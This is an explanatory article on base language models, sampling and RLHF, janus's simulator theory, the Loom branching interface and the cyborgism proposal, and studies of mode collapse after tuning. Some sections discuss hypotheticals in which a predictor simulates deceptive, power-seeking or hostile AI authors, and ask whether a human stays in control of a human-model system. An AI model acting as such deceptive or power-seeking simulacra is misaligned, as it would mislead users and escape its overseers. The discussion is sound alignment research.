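# How the loss of base-model access affected alignment research that used language models as predictors

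## What is a base model, and what does using it as a predictor mean?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to everything that might come next, and a program can use those probabilities to generate a continuation. Developers make assistants such as ChatGPT by training base models further to answer questions and follow instructions.

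AI alignment studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. After OpenAI released its model GPT-3 in 2020, some alignment researchers worked directly with base models. They generated many continuations of the same text and kept the useful ones. They argued that a person steering a text predictor was safer than an AI agent working on its own. Starting in 2023, OpenAI withdrew the models these researchers relied on and gave only a few of them special access.

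### Next-token prediction, sampling and temperature

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model outputs a conditional distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), which gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages.

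A program generates text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Because the draw is random, the same context can lead to many different continuations. Changing the context makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, which *Out of One, Many* (2022) calls conditioning. Prompting a base model is only conditioning, because the prompt is the first part of a document and the model has no separate channel for instructions.

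A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. Inside the model each token i has a raw score uᵢ, and the program converts scores into probabilities at temperature T with a formula that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give as

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this returns the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry leaves at" and only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the three numbers become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

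| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| dawn | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| six | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Always choosing the most likely option does not produce the best text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a predecessor of GPT-3, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A search for the most probable continuation got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling at T = 1 avoided the loop but produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues attribute the loop to feedback, since each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one. They blame the gibberish on the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together come up too often.

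Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the sampled text says the ferry leaves at noon (probability now 0.625) or at dawn (0.375), and never at six. GPT-2 is a weak model by later standards, but anyone who samples from a base model has to balance variety against coherence.

### Scoring a text the model did not write

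A base model can be useful without generating anything. Hand it a finished text, and it will supply the probability it would have given to each token in turn. The product of these is the probability of the whole text. Products of many small numbers become unmanageably tiny, so people add logarithms:

log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the context and y is the text to score. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes computing the score by joining the two texts, passing them through the model once, and adding the log probabilities of the tokens in y.

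In an example with invented numbers, a model scores "The streets were wet" and "The streets were dry" as continuations of "It rained all night." Each word counts as one token. In both sentences, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.2, "streets" 0.05 and "were" 0.4. It then gives "wet" 0.3 and "dry" 0.01. Adding the natural logarithms of these probabilities gives the first sentence a score of −1.61 − 3.00 − 0.92 − 1.20 = −6.73 and the second a score of −10.13. The gap of 3.40 means the model assigns the first sentence 30 times the probability of the second.

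Length distorts such comparisons because every extra token adds a negative number to the total. If the first sentence continued with "and shining", and those two tokens had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, its total would drop to −11.33, below that of the sentence about dry streets. Dividing each total by the number of tokens corrects this, giving −1.89 per token for the longer sentence and −2.53 for the one about dry streets. Biderman and colleagues also describe dividing by length in bytes, and subtracting the score that the text gets without the context to measure how much the context contributes.

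Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions in this way, by comparing the likelihood of each answer. The method is still in use. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) sums and averages token log probabilities to measure a model's preference among answer choices. Brown and colleagues also used the probabilities to learn about the training text. After contexts like "The detective was a", GPT-3 gave male words a higher probability than female ones for 83% of 388 occupations. A high probability therefore doesn't show that a text is true or good. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which Biderman and colleagues point out many commercial interfaces don't return.

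### What instruction tuning and RLHF change

Brown and colleagues wrote that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking "goal-directed actions rather than just ...", and they suggested learning the objective from people. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT as the new default for customers.

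One prompt from that announcement, which Linköping University reprints in its teaching slides, is "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old, while InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth so that everyone could see them.

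GPT-3 was trained to predict the text that comes next. Given a writing exercise, it may reasonably produce another one, because the prompt could well come from a list of exercises. To get an answer from a base model, a user has to write a document in which an answer is the likely continuation. Brown and colleagues did this by putting worked examples, typically 10 to 100, before the question. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% without examples. Nothing in the prompt showed that the passage ended after one word, so the model also gave probability to longer continuations. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format made the task clear and raised the score to 86%.

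Tuning removes the need for such staging. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations; training of this sort, on examples of instructions and good responses, is instruction tuning. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. It gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and its training minimises

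−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates responses and training shifts it towards those that score well. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

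A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far in pursuit of the score. In its basic form, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model after the first step and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, each response would have a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e², or about 7.4. So the tuned model's probabilities mix how expected a text is with how much raters would like it, and someone who wants a plain estimate of what comes next can no longer read it off.

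Most customers wanted answers, and InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at giving them. Contractors preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. OpenAI said that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing and data used to train GPT-3, and described the effect as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

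### Agents, oracles and predictors

The alignment literature has long sorted AI systems by how they relate to goals. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay on using base models for alignment research, defines an agent as a system that can be modeled well as having goals or preferences and that deliberately selects actions to achieve them. An oracle answers questions. An agent given the goal of stopping global warming would start working toward it, while an oracle asked how best to stop global warming would return a plan and wait for the next question.

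A non-agentic predictor outputs what is likely to come next, rather than choosing outputs to achieve a goal. Given the same question about global warming, it might continue with a sound plan, an angry forum post, or question two of a school exam. *Cyborgism* notes that the most correct answers are a small fraction of the possible continuations of a document that opens with a question. A predictor can act as an oracle, but only in a document where an oracle's answer is a likely continuation.

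*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) adds a condition called myopia. A myopic model makes each output the best prediction it can at that point, and never picks an early output to make later ones easier to predict. A system without this property would be an agent whose goal was accuracy, and it could have a reason to write dull, repetitive text or, in an extreme case, to interfere with the world to make it more predictable.

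### The simulator and its simulacra

In September 2022 a researcher who writes under the name janus published "Simulators", an essay whose central claim is that a base model is distinct from the characters it generates. Janus calls the model a simulator and calls the characters and processes that appear in its text simulacra (singular simulacrum). The essay also argues that base models don't fit the category of agent or oracle.

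Janus compares a base model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern the pen of a student who fails an exam and the pen of one who passes, but we attribute each result to the student. Likewise, a base model can give a wrong answer after one prompt and a right answer after another, and on janus's account each result belongs primarily to the simulacrum that the prompt set up. The model can generate a story with a thief and a detective who have opposite aims, and both can disappear when the scene changes. Some simulacra are not characters at all, such as a weather log or the output of a computer program.

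Janus supports this with an argument about how GPT-3 was trained. The training text was already written, so the model's predictions could not change what came next. Training therefore rewarded outputs only for matching the next token, never for their consequences. Janus concludes that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own ability. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

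Under this thesis, the simulator need not share its characters' goals, but those characters can still plan, persuade and deceive, and a reader who acts on their words will be affected whatever the underlying model is like. The essay also does not establish what happens inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues list rival hypotheses about what a large language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that maximises long-run predictive accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They adopt the predictive reading to ask what would follow from it.

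### Why a predictor without goals seemed worth having

Much alignment research is motivated by the fear of a capable agent whose goals differ from its builders' goals. Such an agent has reason to resist correction, because correction would interfere with its goals. A system that could do intellectual work without having goals of its own would lack that reason.

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons for hope. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which they think is basically right. If a predictor can model any sort of author, careful prompting should be able to get it to model a helpful one. The second is that "predict the next observation" is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a model that really pursues it than it would be with a more complicated objective. They imagine conditioning a future model on a researcher starting a project, then asking for a record of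 the outcome one year later. To predict that record well, the model would have to work out what the researcher would have found.

They warn that a model prompted for brilliant research from the future may treat an AI system, possibly a hostile one, as the likely author and predict what that system would write. Much of their paper is about choosing prompts that keep the model predicting human authors. They still call conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models.

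*Cyborgism* bases its argument more on the division of labour. It proposes that the human supply all the goals and steer a base model through Loom, an interface that displays many continuations as a branching tree. The essay treats the erratic output of base models as an advantage here, because wide variation makes a very good continuation more likely. That helps a researcher who reads twenty continuations and keeps one, whereas a product for millions of customers has to limit its worst answers.

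## How did researchers steer base models with Loom, and what did cyborgism propose?

Loom grew out of the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, which in the summer of 2020 was the only public way to use GPT-3. The player typed an action and the model narrated what happened next. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes playing for hours a day and soon letting the model write long passages instead of taking turns. Janus edited a few words and pressed the retry button whenever the story went wrong.

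The retry button mattered most. GPT-3's first attempt was typically far below the best it could produce, and often more than one attempt was worth continuing. Each retry took about 15 seconds, and AI Dungeon couldn't keep alternative branches, so janus saved them in linked documents and later in a diagramming program. Then janus wrote a web app that ran many AI Dungeon games at once through automated browsers and displayed up to a dozen continuations of the same text. Choosing from more of the same model's output improved the writing so sharply that janus almost believed the company had installed a stronger model.

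In one of the resulting stories, a character spoke of a "Loom of Time" that wove possible histories together. Janus later got access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send text to a model, and built Loom.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) set out the idea behind such tools in *Multiversal views on language models*. They describe a language model as a multiverse generator. A passage has many possible continuations, each of which has many more, and an ordinary interface shows one path through this tree. They compare this branching to the way people imagine alternatives when they read and write fiction. They also built and tested a branching interface for GPT-3. The paper is about fiction and reports early impressions. The full case for using such an interface in alignment research came two years later.

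### The procedure

A session with Loom goes roughly as follows.

1. The user writes the opening of a document in which useful text might appear. Janus has used stories, comment threads, instruction manuals and collections of quotations.
2. The user sets the temperature, the length of each continuation and the number of continuations, N. Loom sends these settings to the model along with the text so far.
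3. Loom displays the N continuations as branches from the point where the text stopped.
4. The user picks one. If it starts well and then goes wrong, the user cuts it at the last good sentence or changes a few words.
5. The user generates another N continuations from the new end of the text, and repeats. Janus usually branches again within a paragraph.
6. The user saves the tree to a file, and can return later to any point in it and take the text in another direction.

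Janus calls this "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing samples at random and discarding those that fail a test. Here the test is a person's judgement. Janus's largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300 pages.

The GitHub user socketteer published a version of the code, *loom*, with some finer controls. A user can select a single token and swap in an alternative, or save an edited passage as a new branch beside the original. Another view plots possible continuations as blocks, and clicking a block redraws the plot from that point. Programmers were still building such tools in 2026, when *First Cloth* recorded a tree of four nodes, two of them written by the untuned version of GPT-4.

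*The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, Jozdien and Nicholas Kees, 2023), a beginner's guide, recommends temperatures between 0.5 and just above 1, and reports that text generated above 1.5 is mostly gibberish. It also reports that base models stay more coherent when the opening demonstrates the behaviour the user wants, and that dialogues work particularly well.

### How much steering selection supplies

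Janus reports writing very little by hand and steering mostly by choosing. Information theory can measure this control in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits.

If a user produces a 2,000-token text in steps of 100 tokens and picks one of four equally likely branches at each step, each choice supplies 2 bits. The 20 choices together supply 40 bits, enough to select one path from 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The user reads 80 short passages to do this, whereas being equally selective without branching would require generating about 1.1 trillion complete texts and keeping one. This comparison somewhat overstates Loom's advantage, because a user who chooses after 100 tokens can't know how each branch would have ended.

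The number of branches per choice affects how much reading those 40 bits cost.

| Branches per choice | Bits per choice | Choices needed for 40 bits | Branches to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 | 120 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6 | 600 |

Many small choices take less reading time than a few large ones, but they use more computing because every request sends the model the entire text so far. Excluding the opening, 20 steps of 100 tokens resend 19,000 tokens of earlier text, while two steps of 1,000 tokens resend only 1,000. *The Compleat Cybornaut* therefore suggests fewer and longer continuations when access is expensive or limited. It also describes a routine of generating 5 to 10 continuations near the start of a tree, where variety is most useful, and fewer than three a few levels further in. Janus generated anywhere from under 5 to more than 100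 continuations at each branching point, depending on how soon a satisfactory one turned up.

By the same arithmetic, selecting for a feature that appears in a fraction p of continuations takes −log₂ p bits. A feature found in a quarter of the branches takes 2 bits, or one choice among four. A feature found in one text out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. That is five such choices if the user can approach the feature gradually, but the user has to read a great many texts if it must appear all at once. Janus noticed a similar limit in practice, and writes of being able to constrain any variable in a story, but only so many at a time.

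Forty bits is an upper limit. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the writer Gwern counts bits in a similar way for AI-generated pictures, and calculates that 5 to 10 rounds of choosing the best of four add at most 20 bits. The true figure is lower when other people could have predicted the choice. Gwern also points out that many of these bits are wasted on rejecting malformed images. Base models produce a lot of malformed text too, and a user who discards three incoherent branches and keeps the fourth improves the text's quality but expresses little preference about its direction.

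Reynolds and McDonell note that branching is useless where one token has a probability above 99%, since nearly every branch will begin the same way. They discuss adaptive branching, which places branches where the model's probabilities are more spread out.

*Language Ex Machina* shows how selection can shape a whole essay. Janus gave code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model sold for writing code, a single heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", then curated the output in Loom with occasional small edits. The result is a long meditation on language, probability and machines. Janus wrote almost none of the words but says the content is "very much due to me". Several readers admired the essay, and some realized only partway through that a model had written it.

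Another reader called the essay fog, and pointed to invented quotations and links that lead nowhere. Janus had warned that not everything in it was literally true, and had selected for ideas and style. Selection can only favour qualities that the chooser can recognise and cares to check. *The Compleat Cybornaut* similarly says that the less a user knows about a subject, the harder it is to write a good opening and to spot what the model has made up.

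### Why the method needs a base model

All of this depends on the branches differing. If a tuned model gives one answer with a probability of 0.97, four samples will all be that answer 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and the user will have nothing to choose between. Even 20 samples will all match more than half the time.

This loss of variety after tuning is called mode collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse*, also on Gwern's website, describes it as a side effect of RLHF and similar training, and *The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that the answers stay similar even at high temperatures. Janus gives mode collapse as one reason for almost always using base models, including davinci and code-davinci-002. The other reason is that tuned models are geared toward conversations with an assistant, and most of janus's documents were not conversations of that kind.

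*The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests using a base model to generate many research directions or questions, then pursuing the best ones with a tuned model, which reasons and recalls facts more reliably. The variety comes from the base model, so losing access to it would remove the stage at which the person has the most options to choose from.

The guide also distinguishes subjects by how much variety they tolerate. A story can take an unexpected turn because readers will assume the author intended it. In a scientific paper, one false claim spoils the argument and makes the model more likely to continue with more bad science. The AI Safety Camp team behind much of this advice tried moral philosophy as a middle case, where a range of answers can be useful. Much technical alignment research seems closer to the scientific paper.

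### The argument of "Cyborgism"

Nicholas Kees and janus published *Cyborgism* in February 2023, shortly after OpenAI released a plan for alignment research in which AI systems would do more and more of the work while people supervised. They wanted to offer an alternative. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI alignment company, had coined the word "cyborgism".

Kees and janus begin their argument with four things that a research assistant needs and a base model lacks, the first of which is goal-directedness. An agent knocked off course tends to return to its goal, but a base model's text wanders, and a small change in wording can completely change its direction. They count this as flexibility, because the model has no preferences of its own that would keep it from following a new line of thought.

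A base model also has trouble staying coherent over long texts. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it predicts what comes next partly from what it has already written, so one wrong answer makes further wrong answers more likely. However, a user can delete the model's context and replace it, while people who get stuck in unproductive ways of thinking about a problem cannot clear their minds at will.

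Base models are also poorly grounded in reality. Unless the prompt contains the date, the model has little evidence of what day it is. For the same reason, it will reason from false or impossible premises without objection and write as almost any character. Finally, base models are not very robust. Their output varies widely and errors accumulate, but researchers can tolerate this if they keep only the best continuations.

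A Loom user keeps the text on course by dropping branches that wander and continuing those that serve the user's goal. Kees and janus define a cyborg as a system of this kind, in which a human and a model both contribute thought but only human preferences coordinate the system. They hoped for much closer integration eventually, and speculated about personalising models for each user and adding eye-tracking data or brain recordings to prompts.

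#### Why not build research assistants?

Developers have to supply those four missing pieces to turn a base model into a research assistant. Kees and janus object that an AI with all four would be the kind of capable autonomous agent they fear, so work on better assistants would shorten the time left to solve alignment.

They also argued that an assistant that lacks the pieces is useful only for narrow tasks, and that by the time it has them, a dangerous agent is probably close. The period in which assistants are both very helpful and safe would therefore be short. They hoped skilled users could make a base model useful before that period began.

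Kees and janus also thought tuning removed much of what a base model could do. They argued that OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep its products on topic and inoffensive, but that alignment researchers did not share those reasons. One commenter disagreed, writing that a model that completes a sentence by making the men doctors and the women nurses has an inaccurate picture of the world, and that a researcher should worry about relying on it even if the output never becomes public.

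#### Why oracles count as nearly agents

Kees and janus extend their case against agents to oracles, arguing that a good oracle needs almost the same four pieces as an agent. It has to try to answer the question, whereas a base model would just continue the document. It must also break a question into parts and keep track of them over many steps, know about the world as it is now, and be reliable. They conclude that an oracle resembles an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside. They say the same of a genie, an AI that carries out an order and then waits for another, because carrying out orders well takes all of an agent's skills.

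Kees and janus claim only that building an oracle would bring developers much closer to dangerous agents. They leave open whether the finished oracle would be safe. How convincing their argument is depends on whether the danger lies mainly in an AI's skills or in its goals. A system might plan an answer carefully and have no goal beyond giving it. But if adding a lasting goal to such a system is easy, developers will have done the hard part by building its skills, and the argument still holds.

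The essay concedes that usefulness and agency are hard to separate, and uses a missile as an example. Engineers can make it more accurate by reshaping it or aiming it more finely, but they can't predict every gust of wind. At some point the obvious improvement is to install a computer that corrects the course in flight, and each such step shifts a little more control from the engineers to the machine.

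Keeping a person in charge limits how much a model can speed up the work. Commenters cited Amdahl's law from computing, which implies that if a model takes over a fraction p of the work, the whole job gets faster by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). With half the work delegated the limit is 2, and with 90% it is 10. One commenter would have been very surprised by an improvement of even 50%. Someone replied that fully autonomous AI would eventually outdo human-steered systems, but that nobody yet knew how much human-steered systems could achieve. *The Compleat Cybornaut* also acknowledges that the human is a bottleneck.

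### Teaching people to do it

*Cyborgism* called for building more tools like Loom and training alignment researchers to use them. The training mattered because the method depended heavily on personal skill. Janus had learned through months of immersion to predict how a model would respond, and few others had done the same.

Kees, under the name Nicholas Kees Dupuis, led a cyborgism team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, an online program in which newcomers try out a research project together. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* lists eleven participants and four outside collaborators, who worked on six projects. The team used Loom with code-davinci-002 throughout and learned to prompt and steer the model with advice from Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, an experienced prompt engineer. Kees fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. The team's summary reports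 that members came to understand language models better and had many ideas for new interfaces, but it does not measure whether anyone did better research. According to a note beneath the summary, GPT-4 wrote most of it.

Cyborgism was also a research subject at MATS, a mentorship program for people entering AI safety. The program's summer 2023 round had 60 scholars and 15 mentors across all subjects (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*).

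*The Compleat Cybornaut*, published in May 2023, passed on what the camp team had learned. Besides the settings and the advice on openings, it announced a planned library of prompts for fields such as philosophy and alignment, so that people who knew a subject would not have to spend hours getting useful text from a base model. It also connected the practice to "model psychology", studying a model's behaviour to infer what goes on inside it. This gave cyborgism a second purpose that did not require the model's text to be good research. Whether the method sped up alignment research is a separate question, and the essay acknowledged that much of its evidence was anecdotal.

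The software was also an obstacle for beginners. One reader of *Cyborgism* tried Loom and found it fun but frustrating. Someone replied in the comments that the open-source version was old and hard to use, while the newer versions were proprietary or not publicly available. Conjecture owned one of the newer versions, Bonsai.

### Is the human the only one steering?

The case for cyborgism as a safe approach rests on the essay's claim that "the human is the only one steering". Several commenters doubted this, and one wrote that the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person remains in control of the cyborg they have become part of. The reply was that the whole point of the project was to find out how to keep the human fully in control. *Cyborgism* lists a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, and says that the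 intuitions involved still need formal definitions.

If each token in the 2,000-token text carries 3 bits of surprise on average (an illustrative figure), the text contains 6,000 bits. The user's choices account for at most 40 of them, or less than 1%, and random sampling from the model's probabilities determines the rest. The user can still shape the text, as an editor can shape a magazine without writing any of it, but leaves most of the detail to the model.

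A more serious limit, which janus notes in describing the method, is that users can select only for what differs between branches. If all four continuations are written as if a proposed safety technique would work, choosing among them won't introduce any doubt. The user has to notice the shared assumption and type an objection. Someone who relies on the model for new ideas may find that assumption hard to notice.

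The model can also influence the person. A commenter who had used similar tools described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, being hurt by what characters said, and sleeping badly. The commenter warned that a model will continue a despairing train of thought as readily as any other. Janus recognised the experience and had designed interfaces to encourage that closeness. Janus replied that seeing several continuations at once had helped because it showed how arbitrary each one was, though text that felt true could still have an effect.

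Kees and janus's main defence is that the model is myopic, so it shapes the text without trying to steer it toward any particular outcome. But this defence applies only to the simulator, not to the characters it generates. One sympathetic commenter thought the claim captured an important truth but called it false when stated without conditions, and asked how to think about simulacra that act like agents.

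In another exchange, a commenter said that the human could be in control, the machine could be in control, or it could be something in between, and thought only the first was likely to be safe enough. A respondent predicted that failure would look less like a struggle between human and machine and more like a new set of goals that neither had held before. The respondent also thought the problem was more manageable in some ways than aligning an autonomous AI, because a person working with a non-agentic model can't suddenly become vastly more capable.

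The claim that no part of the system except the human is pursuing a long-term goal is narrower than the claim that the human controls the result, and easier to defend. The narrower claim depends on the base model being a predictor without goals, and on the user not being led by a character in the generated text that has goals.

### The risk of helping capabilities research

Kees and janus worried most that tools for helping alignment researchers think would probably also help everyone else in AI, including those making systems more powerful. They called this the weakest link in their plan. They had some hope that a tool for developing ideas in prose might favour alignment research, which was wordier and more philosophical than capabilities research and relied less on experiments with quick results. They still expected most of what they built to be useful for both.

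Loom could also contribute to capabilities more directly. Each session records which continuations a person preferred, and those records could be used to train a model to do the choosing. The essay warns that people will always be tempted to automate the human part like this. But it also proposes tuning models on data from cyborgs at work, so that the models come closer to the user's own thinking, and acknowledges in a footnote that this could become ordinary capabilities research if done carelessly.

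They suggested first avoiding public demonstrations and tools that anyone could use straight away. If that was not enough, they would keep much of the work secret and restrict access to the tools. They expected these barriers to weaken as the tools became more effective, and said they had to be willing to shut the project down if the risk grew too great.

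## What did researchers learn by comparing untuned models with tuned ones?

Base models are also useful as controls in experiments on tuning. A tuned model starts as a copy of a base model, so if the two respond differently to the same input, the tuning must be the cause. For example, an assistant that flatters its users may have learned to do so from the web, where people flatter each other, or from the tuning, and researchers can't tell which by studying the assistant alone.

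*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) uses base models as a control when testing whether language models predict the correct direction of 141 differences between groups of people. Two halves of the human data agree on the direction of 95% of these differences, but the tuned version of Llama 3.1 gets only 69.5% right. The base versions of seven model families score between 53.5% and 69.9%, so tuning did not create the shortfall.

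Comparing untuned and tuned models requires matched checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved before and after tuning. Some comparisons need only samples from each checkpoint, but measuring a model's confidence usually requires log probabilities, and studying its internal activity requires its parameters.

### Mode collapse in text-davinci-002

Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022) popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. Janus, who then worked at Conjecture, sent the same prompts to davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and to text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI's API returned samples and the probabilities of the most likely tokens for both models, so any customer could have made the same comparison.

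Given the prompt "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 repeatedly generated replies that the question had no one answer. It assigned most tokens in these replies a very high probability, frequently above 99%. Janus then edited a reply partway through and had the model continue from there. Even after Janus inserted a remark about people who mistake shadows for substance, the reply ended with exactly the same sentence, which left it to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus calls such an ending an attractor, and found nothing like it in davinci.

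Researchers also prompted the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. An even spread would give each number a probability of about 1%. Davinci came fairly close, with 42 slightly more likely than the other numbers, while text-davinci-002 made 97 by far the most likely. When the prompt was reworded, text-davinci-002's most likely number changed, and usually had a probability of 10% to 70%.

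People are also bad at choosing random numbers, so a good prediction of what a person would say may also be uneven. To rule out this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number. But when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, its distribution was flatter than davinci's. The tuned model could still spread probability evenly, but tuning had changed the contexts in which it did so.

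Some people suggested to janus that tuning had only lowered the effective temperature. If so, raising the temperature should have restored the variety. At 1.4 the replies changed little, and at 1.9 they became incoherent before they departed from the template. The temperature formula shows how this can happen. Suppose, as an invented example, that one token has a probability of 0.99, ten sensible alternatives have about 0.001 each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens have one in a billion each. At a temperature of 1.9, the nonsensical tokens would together have a probability of about 42%, and the sensible alternatives about 12%.

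| Temperature | Dominant token | Ten sensible alternatives, together | 50,000 nonsensical tokens, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 92% | 7% | 2% |
| 1.9 | 46% | 12% | 42% |

The nonsense overtakes the sensible alternatives because there is so much more of it.

Collapse isn't always a fault. If a statement has an 80% chance of being true, a base model that predicts a yes-or-no answer should output "yes" 80% of the time, but an assistant should output "probably" every time.

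### The correction

Janus originally titled the post "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Janus issued a correction eleven days later, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

Janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the explanation. The blogger Scott Alexander had made the same assumption in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022), which reports that a tuned GPT-3 gave 63 a 36% probability as its "random" number and attributes this to training with human feedback. OpenAI had given a public clue in a side note to its InstructGPT announcement, where it mentioned that the models in its API used a "similar but slightly different" method.

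RLHF may still have had an indirect effect. The highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, and if some of those had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), also from Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model's answers did not concentrate on 97, and across four random-number prompts the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models.

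The replication also weakened one of janus's other examples. When text-davinci-002 continued a story about a lawyer for Google's LaMDA chatbot, the narrator kept walking out. In the replication, the narrator also left in six of davinci's first ten continuations. But the replication used a temperature of 0.3. At that temperature, an option that was originally twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely, which would have exaggerated any preference davinci had.

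One commenter doubted that token probabilities were the right thing to measure. A model can phrase each sentence in many ways and still have its text always lead to the same outcome. Janus had heard of such a case from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had accidentally over-trained a model to get high scores from a network that rated text for positive sentiment, and the model's stories all ended up at wedding parties.

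Janus also compared text-davinci-002 with the wrong untuned model, davinci. In a footnote, janus wrote that the true base was probably code-davinci-002. The replication also used davinci as the base until commenters pointed out the mistake, and one of them added that OpenAI was now removing code-davinci-002. Janus's random-number result still holds with code-davinci-002 as the control, because its predictions were usually very similar to davinci's.

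So janus had described text-davinci-002's behaviour accurately but had been wrong about how OpenAI trained it and had probably compared it with the wrong base model. An outsider with an API can show that two models behave differently, but has to know how the developer made each model to say that a particular kind of training caused the difference. In this case, that information came from people, not from another experiment.

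### Finding where variety is lost

Developers of fully open models publish their training data and methods and release a checkpoint after each training stage, so researchers can study janus's question without guessing. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the samples differed in meaning.

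Two versions of Olmo 3 go through instruction tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The preference training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reasoning version, Think, lost 62% of the base model's diversity during instruction tuning and another 4% during DPO. The conversational version, Instruct, lost 38% during instruction tuning and another 23% during DPO. They finished with similar amounts of the base model's diversity, 38% and 34%.

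Karouzos and colleagues link these differences in diversity to the training data. Think learned from the outputs of only two other models, while Instruct had broader sources. Instruct's training started from the Think checkpoint and restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, but they show that the name of a training method doesn't predict how much diversity it will remove.

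The results also support the commenter's point about wedding parties. On a creative writing task, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Tuning improved the stories, and an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On some tasks, part of the lost variety was wrong answers. For one set of programming problems, the drop in variety among correct solutions was only 38% as large as the drop among all solutions.

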